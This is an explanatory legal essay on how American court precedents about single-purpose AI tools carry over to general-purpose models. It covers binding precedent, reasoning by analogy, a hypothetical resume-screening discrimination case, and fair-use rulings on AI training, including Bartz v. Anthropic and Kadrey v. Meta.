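# How court rulings on narrow AI systems apply to general-purpose models

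## What is a precedent, and what separates a narrow AI system from a general-purpose model?

Much of the American law on artificial intelligence (AI) comes from judges deciding individual lawsuits. The earlier suits concerned software with a single job, such as searching case law, helping a driver stay in lane, choosing the next video in a feed, or screening job applicants. Judges now also face suits over models such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, translate, draw and program, and which other companies build into their own products. Lawyers in the newer suits cite the older rulings. A judge can then extend an older ruling, which means applying its rule to a kind of case the earlier court did not consider. Or the judge can distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a legally important way.

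How do judges make that choice in copyright, product liability and discrimination cases when the old ruling concerned a single-purpose tool and the new case concerns a model that can do many different tasks with text, images or code? Can case-by-case rulings keep pace with the technology, and if not, when do legislatures and regulators have to act?

### Which courts bind which

The United States is a common-law country, so a court's decision on a question carries weight when the same question comes up again. The earlier decision is called a precedent, and the practice of following it is called *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a guide for law students at Georgetown University, distinguishes binding precedents, which a later court must follow, from persuasive ones, which carry weight only as far as their reasoning convinces the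 court.

The federal courts have three levels, with the Supreme Court at the top. U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* lists 94 district courts, which establish the facts of a dispute and apply the law to them, and 13 courts of appeals, which check whether the lower court applied the law correctly. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region, called a circuit. The thirteenth, the Federal Circuit, hears appeals from the whole country on patents and a few other subjects.

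A federal appeals court's decision binds the lower federal courts in its region, but not courts elsewhere. For example, a Third Circuit decision binds a district judge in Delaware. In California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, the same decision is only persuasive, and the Ninth Circuit may reach the opposite result. The Supreme Court can settle such a conflict, but it chooses which cases to hear. It receives about 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and grants 50 to 80, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*. A copyright question can therefore have different answers in different parts of the country for years.

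In each circuit, a panel of three judges usually hears an appeal. Once a panel publishes an opinion on an issue, no later panel can overrule it, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains. Only the Supreme Court or the circuit's judges sitting together (*en banc*), which they rarely do, can overrule it.

A district judge's ruling binds no other judge, because district courts are the lowest level. The Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, that such a ruling is not binding in another district, in the same district, or "even upon the same judge in a different case". Some district judges follow a colleague's ruling anyway out of comity, or courtesy between judges. Courts can treat this courtesy as a duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within the Same District?* (2010) cites an Ohio federal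 court that called itself "bound" by its own earlier judgments. The judge in the 1927 New York case that the court cited for this wrote only of comity, and then departed from the earlier ruling. So two judges in one courthouse can disagree about whether training a model on books is lawful, and both rulings stand until somebody appeals.

State courts are a separate system with their own trial courts, appeals courts and supreme courts. This matters for AI because copyright is federal law, liability for dangerous products is mostly state law, and discrimination law comes from both. Federal courts can still hear a suit under state law, for instance when the parties live in different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The federal judge then applies the state's law, but as Wayne points out, federal district and circuit decisions do not bind state courts. If a federal judge rules that a chatbot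 counts as a product under a state's law, that state's courts can still disagree.

### Holding and dictum

A binding precedent binds later courts only through its holding, the part of the decision that was necessary to its result. Anything else in the opinion is dictum (plural *dicta*), which later courts may follow or ignore. Coale (2024), in *A Common Law for the Age of Amici*, traces one reason for this rule to Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) that judges examine the question before them with care, while the bearing of their principles on other cases is "seldom completely investigated". The other reason is legitimacy, because courts have authority to resolve disputes, and a judge who announces rules beyond the dispute at hand comes close to legislating.

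Both reasons apply with some force to AI. A judge who remarks on chatbots in a case about a legal search engine has heard no evidence on how chatbots work and no argument from the companies that make them. A middle category, judicial dictum, covers questions that the parties briefed and argued but that turned out not to affect the result. Later courts may treat a considered statement on such a question as a kind of precedent.

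The word "necessary" is less clear than the rule suggests. Tyler, in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, finds four different meanings in recent Supreme Court opinions. On the narrowest, the holding is only that these facts lead to this outcome. On the wider ones, it is the main rationale, any proposition without which the outcome would have changed, or any step in the court's reasoning to the outcome. In Tyler's example, a law bans vehicles from a park, and a court throws out a tricycle rider's conviction because human-powered objects are not vehicles. On the narrowest meaning, a later court may still uphold a bicycle rider's conviction if it can give a reason that would still let the tricycle rider go free. If the rationale is binding, the bicycle rider goes free as well. Similarly, a later judge can read a ruling against one hiring program as a decision about that program's facts or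 as a rule for all software that ranks people.

The Ninth Circuit and the state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota define a holding more broadly, as any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case, whether or not the result depended on it. Tyler shows the difference with *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a dispute over appointments that the president made while the Senate was in a three-day recess. The Supreme Court first ruled that the president may make appointments during breaks within a Senate session, and may fill posts that were already vacant. It then decided the case on the separate ground that three days was too short. The first two rulings are dicta under the usual test but would be holdings under the Ninth Circuit's.

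The Ninth Circuit's broader definition of what counts as binding matters for AI because the circuit includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. An appellate opinion on AI from the Ninth Circuit will tend to contain more binding law than the same opinion from another circuit. Tyler found that the court followed its own precedents more often in disputes over dictum after it adopted the broader definition, but warns that the definition also gives judges an incentive to overreach.

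The distinction between holding and dictum may restrain lower courts less in practice than in theory. Klein (2013), in *Dicta, schmicta*, found that federal courts of appeals and state courts meaningfully invoke it in about one case in 4,000, and federal district courts in about one in 2,000. Most cases probably involve no disputed dictum, so these rates do not measure how judges respond when one side argues that a statement is dictum. But they do suggest that lower courts can give a higher court's passing remark about AI more weight than it formally has.

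### What a ruling at each stage settles

Journalists often report that a court "ruled" on AI without mentioning the stage of the case, and the stage determines how much the ruling settles.

A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which law the defendant broke. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. The judge decides the motion by assuming that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. A denial means that the claim could succeed if the plaintiff proves those facts, but the court has not yet found that, for example, a chatbot injured anyone or a hiring program discriminated. If the judge grants the motion for failure to state a claim, the judge has concluded that the law offers no remedy even if the allegations are true, though judges often let plaintiffs amend the complaint and try again.

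The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge can grant it only if no material fact is genuinely disputed, because at this stage a judge may decide questions of law but may not choose between conflicting accounts of the facts. The ruling can cover the whole case or only some claims. A summary judgment on AI generally carries more weight with other courts than a ruling on a motion to dismiss, because the judge has seen evidence of how the system works.

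A trial decides the facts still in dispute. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A jury's verdict settles who pays in that case, but jurors give no reasons for it, so even a verdict for a large sum creates no precedent.

On appeal, the parties generally may not introduce new evidence or arguments. The judges accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and decide whether the court applied the law correctly. In the federal courts, this is the first stage that produces precedent binding on other judges.

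Many AI disputes will never get that far. U.S. Courts notes that the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, either by a judge's order or by settlement, and a settlement leaves the legal question unresolved. A party can generally appeal only from a final decision that resolves the whole case, with exceptions such as injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). A plaintiff can therefore appeal at once if the judge dismisses the whole case, but a defendant who loses a motion to dismiss usually has to keep litigating or settle. As a result, an early ruling that throws out a claim against an AI company can reach a court of appeals quickly, while one that lets the claim go forward is likely to remain the view of a single district judge for a long time.

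### Narrow, general-purpose and generative

A narrow AI system is one that a company builds and sells for a single task, such as the legal search tool of the startup ROSS Intelligence, over which Thomson Reuters won an appeal in September 2026. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and firms other than its developer usually build it into products. A model is the trained core that turns an input into an output, while a system adds the software, hardware and user interface around it, according to Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand government fact sheet. ChatGPT, for example, is a system with OpenAI's GPT models inside it.

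The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, offers a useful legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, although it does not bind American courts. Article 3(63) covers models that display "significant generality", are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before their release.

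That wording gives a developer little to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb with two conditions. The model must have been trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), and it must be able to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The rule of thumb has exceptions. A model that meets both conditions but can only transcribe speech is still narrow, and a smaller model that competently performs many tasks is still general-purpose.

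Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code. Other AI ranks, scores or retrieves what already exists. People often use "generative" and "general-purpose" as if they meant the same thing, but they answer different questions, one about the kind of output and the other about the number of tasks. Some familiar products show this:

| Product | Tasks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Program that scores job applicants | One | A score; not generative |
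| App that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice | One | New audio; generative |
| Chatbot assistant such as ChatGPT | Many | New text, images and code; generative |
| Applicant-scoring program that runs on a chatbot's model | One as sold, many in the model underneath | A score, from a model that could also have written a letter |

The last row is the awkward one for courts because the product is a narrow system that contains a general-purpose generative model, and the applicant sees only a rejection.

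Legal texts add to the confusion between generative and general-purpose models. The EU AI Act's *Recital 99* calls large generative models "a typical example" of general-purpose ones, and the Commission's rule of thumb uses the ability to generate as evidence of generality. American judges also distinguish generative AI from other AI. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the Third Circuit made a point of saying that the ROSS case did not concern generative AI. That distinction may well be the one that matters for copyright, since new text can compete with the texts a developer copied. It is much less useful in a discrimination case, where the harm comes from a score. It also does not help a judge decide how far a developer must answer for a use that a customer invented, because that depends on how many things the model can do.

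### What differs in law

Four features of general-purpose models affect whether an old ruling applies to them, but none is wholly new. Recommendation feeds already show each user something different, carmakers update their software, and employers usually buy their screening programs from someone else. Because general-purpose models differ from narrow systems mostly in degree, lawyers can argue either way about whether a ruling applies.

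A general-purpose model has uses that its developer did not choose, because users decide whether to ask it about a lease, a rash or a history essay. The maker of a résumé screener, by contrast, knows what customers will do with it and can test it for that use. Courts often ask why a defendant copied a work, or which uses of a product its maker should have foreseen, and these questions usually have one answer when the product is a narrow tool.

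Several firms may stand between the developer and the person who complains. One firm trains the model, another adjusts it with further training, a third builds an application, and a deployer uses the application with customers or job applicants. EU rules require developers to give documentation to the firms that build on their models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. American liability law has no such threshold, so judges have to divide responsibility using older rules about suppliers, components and agents.

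A chatbot's output varies with the prompt, the instruction that a user types, and can differ even when two users type the same thing, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. An applicant-scoring formula, by contrast, normally gives the same résumé the same score each time, and an expert witness can rerun it on thousands of others. A plaintiff with a record of one harmful chatbot conversation can show that the model is able to produce such a reply, but not how often it does. The defendant can respond that the user's prompts caused it.

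Finally, developers replace their models often, sometimes several times a year, and the evidence in a lawsuit concerns the version that was running when the harm occurred. The company may have withdrawn that version by the time of judgment. How much this weakens the ruling as a precedent depends on the basis for the holding. A holding based on something the developer did, such as copying books to train a model, also applies to the next version if the developer does the same again. But if the holding is based on how the model behaved, the next defendant can argue, perhaps correctly, that its model behaves differently.

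## How does a judge decide whether an old ruling covers a new kind of system?

An old ruling can bear on a new case as a precedent or as an analogy, a distinction the legal philosopher Grant Lamond explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. If the new facts fall within the earlier holding, a court bound by the ruling must follow it or distinguish it. If the facts fall outside the holding, a judge may still think the two cases similar enough to deserve the same result, but weighs that analogy with the other arguments and is free to reject it.

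A judge who dislikes an old ruling can avoid it more easily when it is only an analogy than when it is a binding precedent. Courts treat a precedent as correct until a court with the power to overrule it does so. Lower courts can distinguish it, but not on a ground that was already present in the earlier case, because that would amount to calling the earlier decision wrong. This limit doesn't apply to analogies. For example, the common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, and by the twentieth century more and more lawyers found the rule objectionable. As Lamond notes, nobody suggested extending it to unmarried couples. Similarly, a judge who thinks courts were too lenient with search engines can refuse chatbots the same leniency if the earlier holdings don't cover chatbots.

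### Reasoning by analogy

The classic account is Edward Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). According to Wilson's review of the book, Levi described three steps: the judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule inherent in the earlier one, and applies that rule to the later one. Levi thought the rule changes as judges apply it. His main illustration, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *legal reasoning*, is the history of "inherently dangerous" objects, whose makers were liable even to people who had not bought from them. New York's highest court put a mislabelled poison in this category in 1852, later added a scaffold and a coffee urn, and in 1916 added a car with a defective wheel. By then the category included almost anything that could injure people if badly made.

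Any two cases have something in common, so a judge has to decide which similarities matter to the legal issue. In Lamond's example, knives resemble guns if the issue is weapons and teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. The choice of comparison can decide the case. The law professor Ryan Calo points out in *Robots as Legal Metaphors* that a judge who compares email to a letter will give it more protection from police searches than one who compares it to a postcard. A chatbot might likewise resemble a search engine in a copyright suit and a salesperson in a suit over bad advice, without any contradiction.

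Cass Sunstein and some other scholars judge an analogy by looking for the principle that best explains a series of past decisions and then asking whether it covers the new case. Starting from cases is attractive partly because people are often surer about concrete cases than about abstract theories. Critics reply that a principle fitted to past decisions will inherit their mistakes. Lamond objects that a principle can apply equally to two cases that are not much alike. He prefers to ask how far the particular reasons for the earlier decision hold in the new case.

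In *Analogical Reasoning in the Common Law* (2014), Lamond separates three uses of analogy. Judges use some analogies to classify new facts, as when they ask whether a chatbot is similar enough to other products to count as a product. They use close analogies to borrow from another branch of the same doctrine, as when they apply fair-use rulings on parody to a fair-use dispute over AI training. They use distant analogies to borrow from a different doctrine, and Lamond thinks these deserve less weight than they often get. On this view, a copyright ruling on a language model gives little support to either side in a discrimination suit over the same model.

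Frederick Schauer would hold later judges to precedents more firmly, treating each precedent as a rule with a presumption against distinguishing it. If he is right, a holding on narrow AI that is broad enough to cover general-purpose models should usually apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that judges distinguish precedents without treating this as needing special justification, and that lower courts distinguish even higher courts' rulings.

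### How generally to state the old rule

Before judges can ask whether a holding covers new facts, they have to decide how general it is. Lamond illustrates the difficulty with a British case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could cause injury if negligently made, so the holding could apply to makers of any of these. Only the last two descriptions would help somebody who falls off a badly made ladder.

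Now imagine that a federal court of appeals rules against the maker of a résumé-scoring program. The program gave low scores to older applicants far more often than to younger ones, and an employer rejected the low scorers without reading their résumés. A later judge could state the rule at three levels of generality:

| The rule as a later judge might state it | Does it cover a general assistant that an employer asks to rank résumés? | Does it cover the same assistant when a landlord asks it to rank tenants? |
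|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell résumé-scoring programs are liable for the unequal rejections that follow | No | No |
| Companies that supply any software with which employers rank applicants are liable for the unequal rejections that follow | Yes | No |
| Companies that supply any software with which people choose between other people are liable for the unequal rejections that follow | Yes | Yes |

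All three versions fit the facts and the result of the imagined case. The earlier court's reasoning is usually the best guide to choosing among them. If the court emphasized that the maker knew what its customers would do with the program, its reasoning supports the narrowest version. If it emphasized the absence of any human check, a wider version fits better, since an employer can skip the check whatever software it uses. Sometimes the opinion doesn't make clear how broadly the ruling applies, and the later judge then has discretion to choose.

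### Horty's reason model

Lamond's own theory is that a precedent records a court's judgment that, in one case, the reasons for one side outweighed the reasons for the other. It does not lay down a rule. The philosopher John Horty formalized this idea in what he calls the reason model.

1. Describe the case as a set of factors, which are facts that count in law for one side or the other. Call the winner's factors W and the loser's factors L.
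2. Record who won and the reason that the court gave. The reason, R, consists of one or more of the factors in W.
3. The decision ranks R above L, and above any part of L. A larger set of the winner's factors that includes R also ranks above L, since more support for the winner cannot weaken the case.
4. A later decision creates a ranking in the same way. The court may reach any decision whose ranking does not contradict the existing one, meaning that no set of factors ends up both above and below another.

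These steps determine exactly when a single precedent binds. The same side must win again if the new case contains every factor in the first court's reason and the earlier loser has no factor that it lacked before. In symbols, the condition is R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L, where W′ and L′ are the factors in the new case that favour the earlier winner and the earlier loser. If the earlier loser does have a new factor, the later court may distinguish the precedent, but its stated reason must include that factor.

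Lawyers more often describe distinguishing an earlier case as narrowing its rule. A later court may add a condition to the rule, as long as the narrowed rule still gives the same result in the earlier case. Horty proved that this account and the reason model allow exactly the same decisions, so judges who think in terms of rules can use the model too.

A competing account, the result model, is based only on the facts and outcome of the old case, not the reason the court gave. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes it as *a fortiori* reasoning, in which a precedent binds only if every difference between the cases makes the new one at least as strong for the same side. In symbols, the condition is W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L. The only change is that W replaces R, so the new case must contain all of the winner's old factors, including those the court did not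 rely on. Precedents therefore bind later courts less often under the result model.

### A résumé-scorer and a general assistant

Suppose that the imagined case against the maker of the résumé-scoring program had these factors:

| For the applicant | For the developer |
|---|---|
| Unequal results: older applicants got low scores far more often | Employer's cut-off: the employer chose the score below which it rejected people |
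| No human check: the employer rejected low scorers without reading their résumés | Ages hidden: the program never received applicants' ages |
| Built for hiring: the developer designed and sold the program to score résumés | |

The applicant won, and the court's reason was the unequal results together with the lack of a human check. The decision therefore ranks those two factors above the employer's cut-off and the hidden ages, whether the developer relies on one of them or both. (Real suits over hiring software also depend on the wording of discrimination statutes, which the example leaves out.)

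In a later case, an employer asks a general-purpose assistant to rank a folder of résumés. A rejected older applicant sues the assistant's developer in a court bound by the first ruling. As in the first case, the results are unequal, nobody read the low-ranked résumés, the employer chose the cut-off, and the software did not have the applicants' ages. The only difference is that the developer did not build the assistant for hiring.

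The applicant must win under the reason model, because both factors in the first court's reason are present and no new factor favors the developer. Under the result model, either side may win, because one factor that favored the applicant in the first case is missing, which makes the applicant's case weaker.

If the employer also wrote its own ranking criteria and typed them into the assistant, the developer has a fact in its favour that was absent from the first case, so either side may win on both models. If the judge rules for the developer, the employer's criteria must be part of the reason, because the first court already ranked the cut-off below the applicant's reason. If the judge rules for the applicant on the same reason as before, that reason now outranks the employer's criteria as well, and the next developer cannot win by pointing to them.

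| New suit | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Another résumé-scoring program, same factors | Applicant must win | Applicant must win |
| General assistant, nothing new for the developer | Applicant must win | Either side may win |
| General assistant, employer wrote the criteria | Either side may win | Either side may win |

The first court could have prevented much of this by also including in its reason the fact that the developer built the program for hiring. The ruling would then not bind later courts in any suit over a general assistant, because no such suit would involve all the facts in that reason.

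Classifying generality itself is harder. The example treats "not built for hiring" as only the absence of a factor for the applicant. A developer would argue that it is a factor in the developer's favour, because nobody can test a model for every use that customers might invent. If the judge accepts that argument, the developer has a new factor and the earlier ruling no longer binds under either model of precedent. The applicant can answer that a company should not benefit from failing to think about hiring. Horty's model does not settle this, because it takes the list of factors as given. I expect much of the argument in real cases to be about how to classify generality.

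The model also doesn't measure how much a new factor matters. Under Lamond's stricter test, a court must follow the precedent unless the new fact makes a stronger case against the earlier result than the earlier facts did on their own. This would stop a judge from distinguishing a ruling because of a trivial difference between two programs. However, the legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

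Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example under the result model in which one plaintiff wins and a later plaintiff with a stronger case loses. Together, the two rulings require a third case to be decided for both sides. A judge then has to look beyond the factors, for example to which court decided each case and when.

### Does new technology need new categories?

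Judges can use these methods for software as well as for ginger beer. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s over whether the methods are enough for new technology or whether it needs its own laws.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, thought existing general rules were enough to decide cases about the internet. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he compared internet law to a course that collects every case about horses, including horse sales, people kicked by horses and prizes at horse shows. He thought students would learn more from courses on contracts and torts, because those courses teach the general rules that decide horse cases. He also warned that lawyers' beliefs about computers are likely to be false and soon out of date, so law that they tailor to computers will be bad law. He thought most online behaviour was easy to classify under existing property principles.

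Courts have long extended old rules to new machines. Pima Open's *Module 5* teaches analogy with a case in which a court treated a steamboat as a "floating inn", and so held its owner to an innkeeper's strict duty to guard a guest's belongings. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) takes a position close to Easterbrook's and rejects calls to "future proof" the law against generative AI.

If Easterbrook is right, old rulings will transfer easily wherever the underlying rule is clear. He thought some of the law was unclear, including fair use, where courts had still not settled when researchers may photocopy journal articles. Two appellate decisions had gone opposite ways, and he wrote that in both "a dime's worth of difference in the facts would alter the outcome". If the law is that unsettled for photocopiers, it will probably be unsettled for AI too, and AI's novelty will not be the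 main cause.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that some rules work only because of unstated facts about the physical world. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is easy to obey. In the 1990s, website operators could not tell whether a visitor was a child. The same rule was therefore much harder to follow online, so much so that the Supreme Court struck down a federal version of it in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). Lessig added that the obstacle was not permanent, because people can redesign the internet's software. That view has held up well. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages.

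In Lessig's view, a ruling applies to a new system only if that system shares the features that the old rule tacitly depended on. A ruling on a résumé-scoring program may depend on its scores being repeatable. A judge who extends the ruling to a chatbot, whose answers vary, has to decide what else counts as proof. Alternatively, a legislature could require developers to keep records that let experts test their models, which would change the technology to suit the rule.

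*Robots in American Law* (Calo, 2016) presents nine case studies from half a century of disputes. In these cases, courts had to decide questions such as whether a robot is "animate" for the purposes of import tariffs, and whether a salvage crew "possesses" a shipwreck that it visits only by unmanned submarine. Calo wrote for Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, that in many of the cases the robot was incidental and the result would probably have been the same without it. This supports Easterbrook. But Calo also found that judges tend to think of robots as machines that do only what they are exactly directed to do, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*. That is wrong for a chatbot, whose developer does not choose its replies. Calo's findings suggest that old rulings will transfer well when little depends on how the machine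 behaves, but badly when a judge relies on an outdated idea of how it works.

Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard argue in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) that new technologies keep raising the same few kinds of legal uncertainty. The first is whether existing law applies. There may be a gap, where no rule seems to fit, or an overlap, where several do, and lawyers can often frame the same situation either way. The developer of the general assistant would tell the court that no rule exists for companies in its position. The applicant would say that discrimination law and product liability both already cover it. Other doubts concern whether a rule that does apply still serves its purpose, and which institution should decide. Crootof and Ard set out three responses: extend the existing law, create new law, or reassess the whole legal regime. Their framework suggests that a judge can decide whether an old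 ruling applies without deciding whether applying it is a good idea, which may be a question for a legislature. It does not predict whether rulings will generally transfer.

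## Do fair-use rulings on search engines and plagiarism checkers cover models that write?

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works, and developers copy an enormous number of works to train a language model. They download or scan texts, clean and duplicate the files, and run them through software that adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next word well. These files legally count as copies even if no person reads them. US copyright law has no special exemption for training, so developers rely on fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying.

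Since 1992, federal appeals courts have repeatedly accepted a fair-use defence from defendants who copied whole works to analyse them. One reverse-engineered video games, and the others ran image search engines, a plagiarism checker and book-search services. None of their systems wrote anything, and authors and AI companies disagree about how much that matters.

### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh:

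1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work (novels and songs get stronger protection than factual works)
3. the amount copied, relative to the whole work
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The Act doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets. In AI cases, the second factor usually favours the authors. The third rarely has much effect on the outcome, because a judge who accepts the purpose of the copying will usually accept as much copying as that purpose requires. Most of the argument is about the first and fourth.

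The modern reading of the first factor comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the rap group 2 Live Crew parodied Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court asked whether the parody merely replaced the original or added "something new, with a further purpose or different character". It called the latter transformative, a term from a 1990 article by the judge Pierre Leval. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it. The Court also limited the fourth factor to harm from substitutes for the original, which excludes any demand a savage parody may destroy by mocking the song.

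*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made the first factor harder to win. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made a series from the portrait. In 2016 his foundation licensed another picture from the series to a magazine publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held that new meaning is not enough by itself. Both pictures served as magazine portraits of Prince, the licence was commercial, and the foundation had no particular justification for using Goldsmith's photograph. The Court judged only that licence and left open whether making the series was fair, since whether copying is fair can depend on its purpose.

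### What the older machines copied and showed

| Ruling | What the defendant copied | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| *Sega v. Accolade* (Ninth Circuit, 1992) | The code of three Sega games, to learn how games work with Sega's console | Accolade's own games, with almost none of Sega's code |
| *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (Ninth Circuit, 2003) | 35 of a photographer's pictures, for an image search engine | Small, low-resolution versions (thumbnails) |
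| *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (Ninth Circuit, 2007) | Photographs of nude models, for Google's image search | Thumbnails that linked to other websites |
| *A.V. v. iParadigms* (Fourth Circuit, 2009) | School essays, for the archive of the plagiarism checker Turnitin | A report on how much of a new essay matched older texts |
| *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (Second Circuit, 2014) | More than ten million books from university libraries | Page numbers and counts of a search term, without any text |
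| *Authors Guild v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2015), known as *Google Books* | More than 20 million books | Snippets of about an eighth of a page |

Accolade won because it had no other way to study the functional parts of Sega's code, which copyright does not protect. Accolade then sold games that competed with Sega's, but the court didn't hold this against the company because it had written those games itself and copyright exists to encourage new works.

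In *Kelly*, the thumbnails helped people find pictures, while the original photographs were meant to be looked at. Enlarging a thumbnail only blurred it, so it could not replace the original. *Perfect 10* was harder because the plaintiff sold small pictures for mobile phones, which thumbnails could have replaced. The Ninth Circuit still held that Google's use was fair. It described a thumbnail as a pointer to information, and there was no evidence that anyone had put one on a phone. Google had taken the pictures from websites that had posted them without permission, but the court held that this did not rule out fair use.

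The students in *iParadigms* argued that nobody would buy an essay that Turnitin already had on file. The Fourth Circuit accepted that the archive might suppress demand. But the archive did not offer anyone a substitute essay, and Turnitin compared the essays for a purpose unrelated to what they expressed.

The Second Circuit called HathiTrust's full-text search "quintessentially transformative" and refused to count lost licence fees for search as market harm, because a searchable index does not replace a book. The court also found it fair, on other grounds, for HathiTrust to give complete copies to people with print disabilities. *Google Books* went further because users saw some of the author's own words. Judge Leval wrote that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use". Google had permanently blocked parts of every book, so even a patient searcher could piece together no more than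 16% of one. The court expected some lost sales, mostly to people who wanted a single fact, which copyright does not protect.

The rulings on search engines and plagiarism checkers support both a narrow rule and a wide one. Under the narrow rule, a company may copy works to help people find or compare them, which is not what a language model does. Under the wide rule, a company may copy works if its product does not deliver their expression to users, which covers most of what a language model does. At a 2024 hearing before Eumi Lee, a federal judge in California, Anthropic cited *Google Books*, *Sega* and *iParadigms*, while the music publishers suing it cited *Warhol* and a ruling against the file-sharing service Napster. Both sides treated the answer as fairly clear, but Lee thought the question was novel, according to *Judge Lee holds marathon hearing re preliminary injunction motion*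 (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two judges in the same California district ruled on whether training a model is fair use within two days of each other in June 2025, both at summary judgment. William Alsup ruled first, in a suit by three authors over Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had set out to build a permanent library of books. According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, it downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis in 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022, knowing that both collections were pirated. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It trained Claude on selections from the library.

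Before he ruled, Alsup asked the parties whether the Second Circuit had held in *Google Books* that Google's original copying of the books was fair, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). He went on to judge Anthropic's copying use by use. Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, quotes his summary:

- Training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair.
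- Scanning the purchased books was fair, because Anthropic only replaced its paper copies with more convenient digital ones.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair.

Alsup's ruling on training depended on the fact that the authors did not claim Claude had given users copies of their books. He wrote that such a claim would make a different case. He relied partly on *HathiTrust*, according to the law firm Kilpatrick, and held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to a market in licences for training. The authors also feared that Claude would help people write competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said copyright law does not protect authors against that kind of competition.

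Judge Alsup was much harder on piracy. He called pirating books that a company could have bought "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately uses the copies for training and then discards them (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic*, 2025). He added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, because Anthropic had kept its pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again. The broad statement is therefore dictum, and the holding covers only the library of pirated copies that Anthropic kept. Anthropic settled before any appeals court could review either part.

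### Kadrey v. Meta

In the second case, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta first tried to license books from publishers, then took them from pirate libraries, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors' revenge*. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup about the first factor. People read the books for entertainment or instruction, while Meta copied them to train a model, which made the use "highly transformative", according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025). The plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on the fourth factor, according to Chauvet and Lam's *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works* (2025).

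The writers who sued Meta argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Judge Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", as quoted in Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books. The argument about fees was circular, because writers can charge for training only if training without a licence is unlawful, which was the question before the court.

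Chhabria also differed from Alsup on piracy. He treated the downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. He thought the source might have counted against Meta if the downloads had helped the pirate libraries, but the authors had no evidence that they did. The case continued on a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books to others while downloading them.

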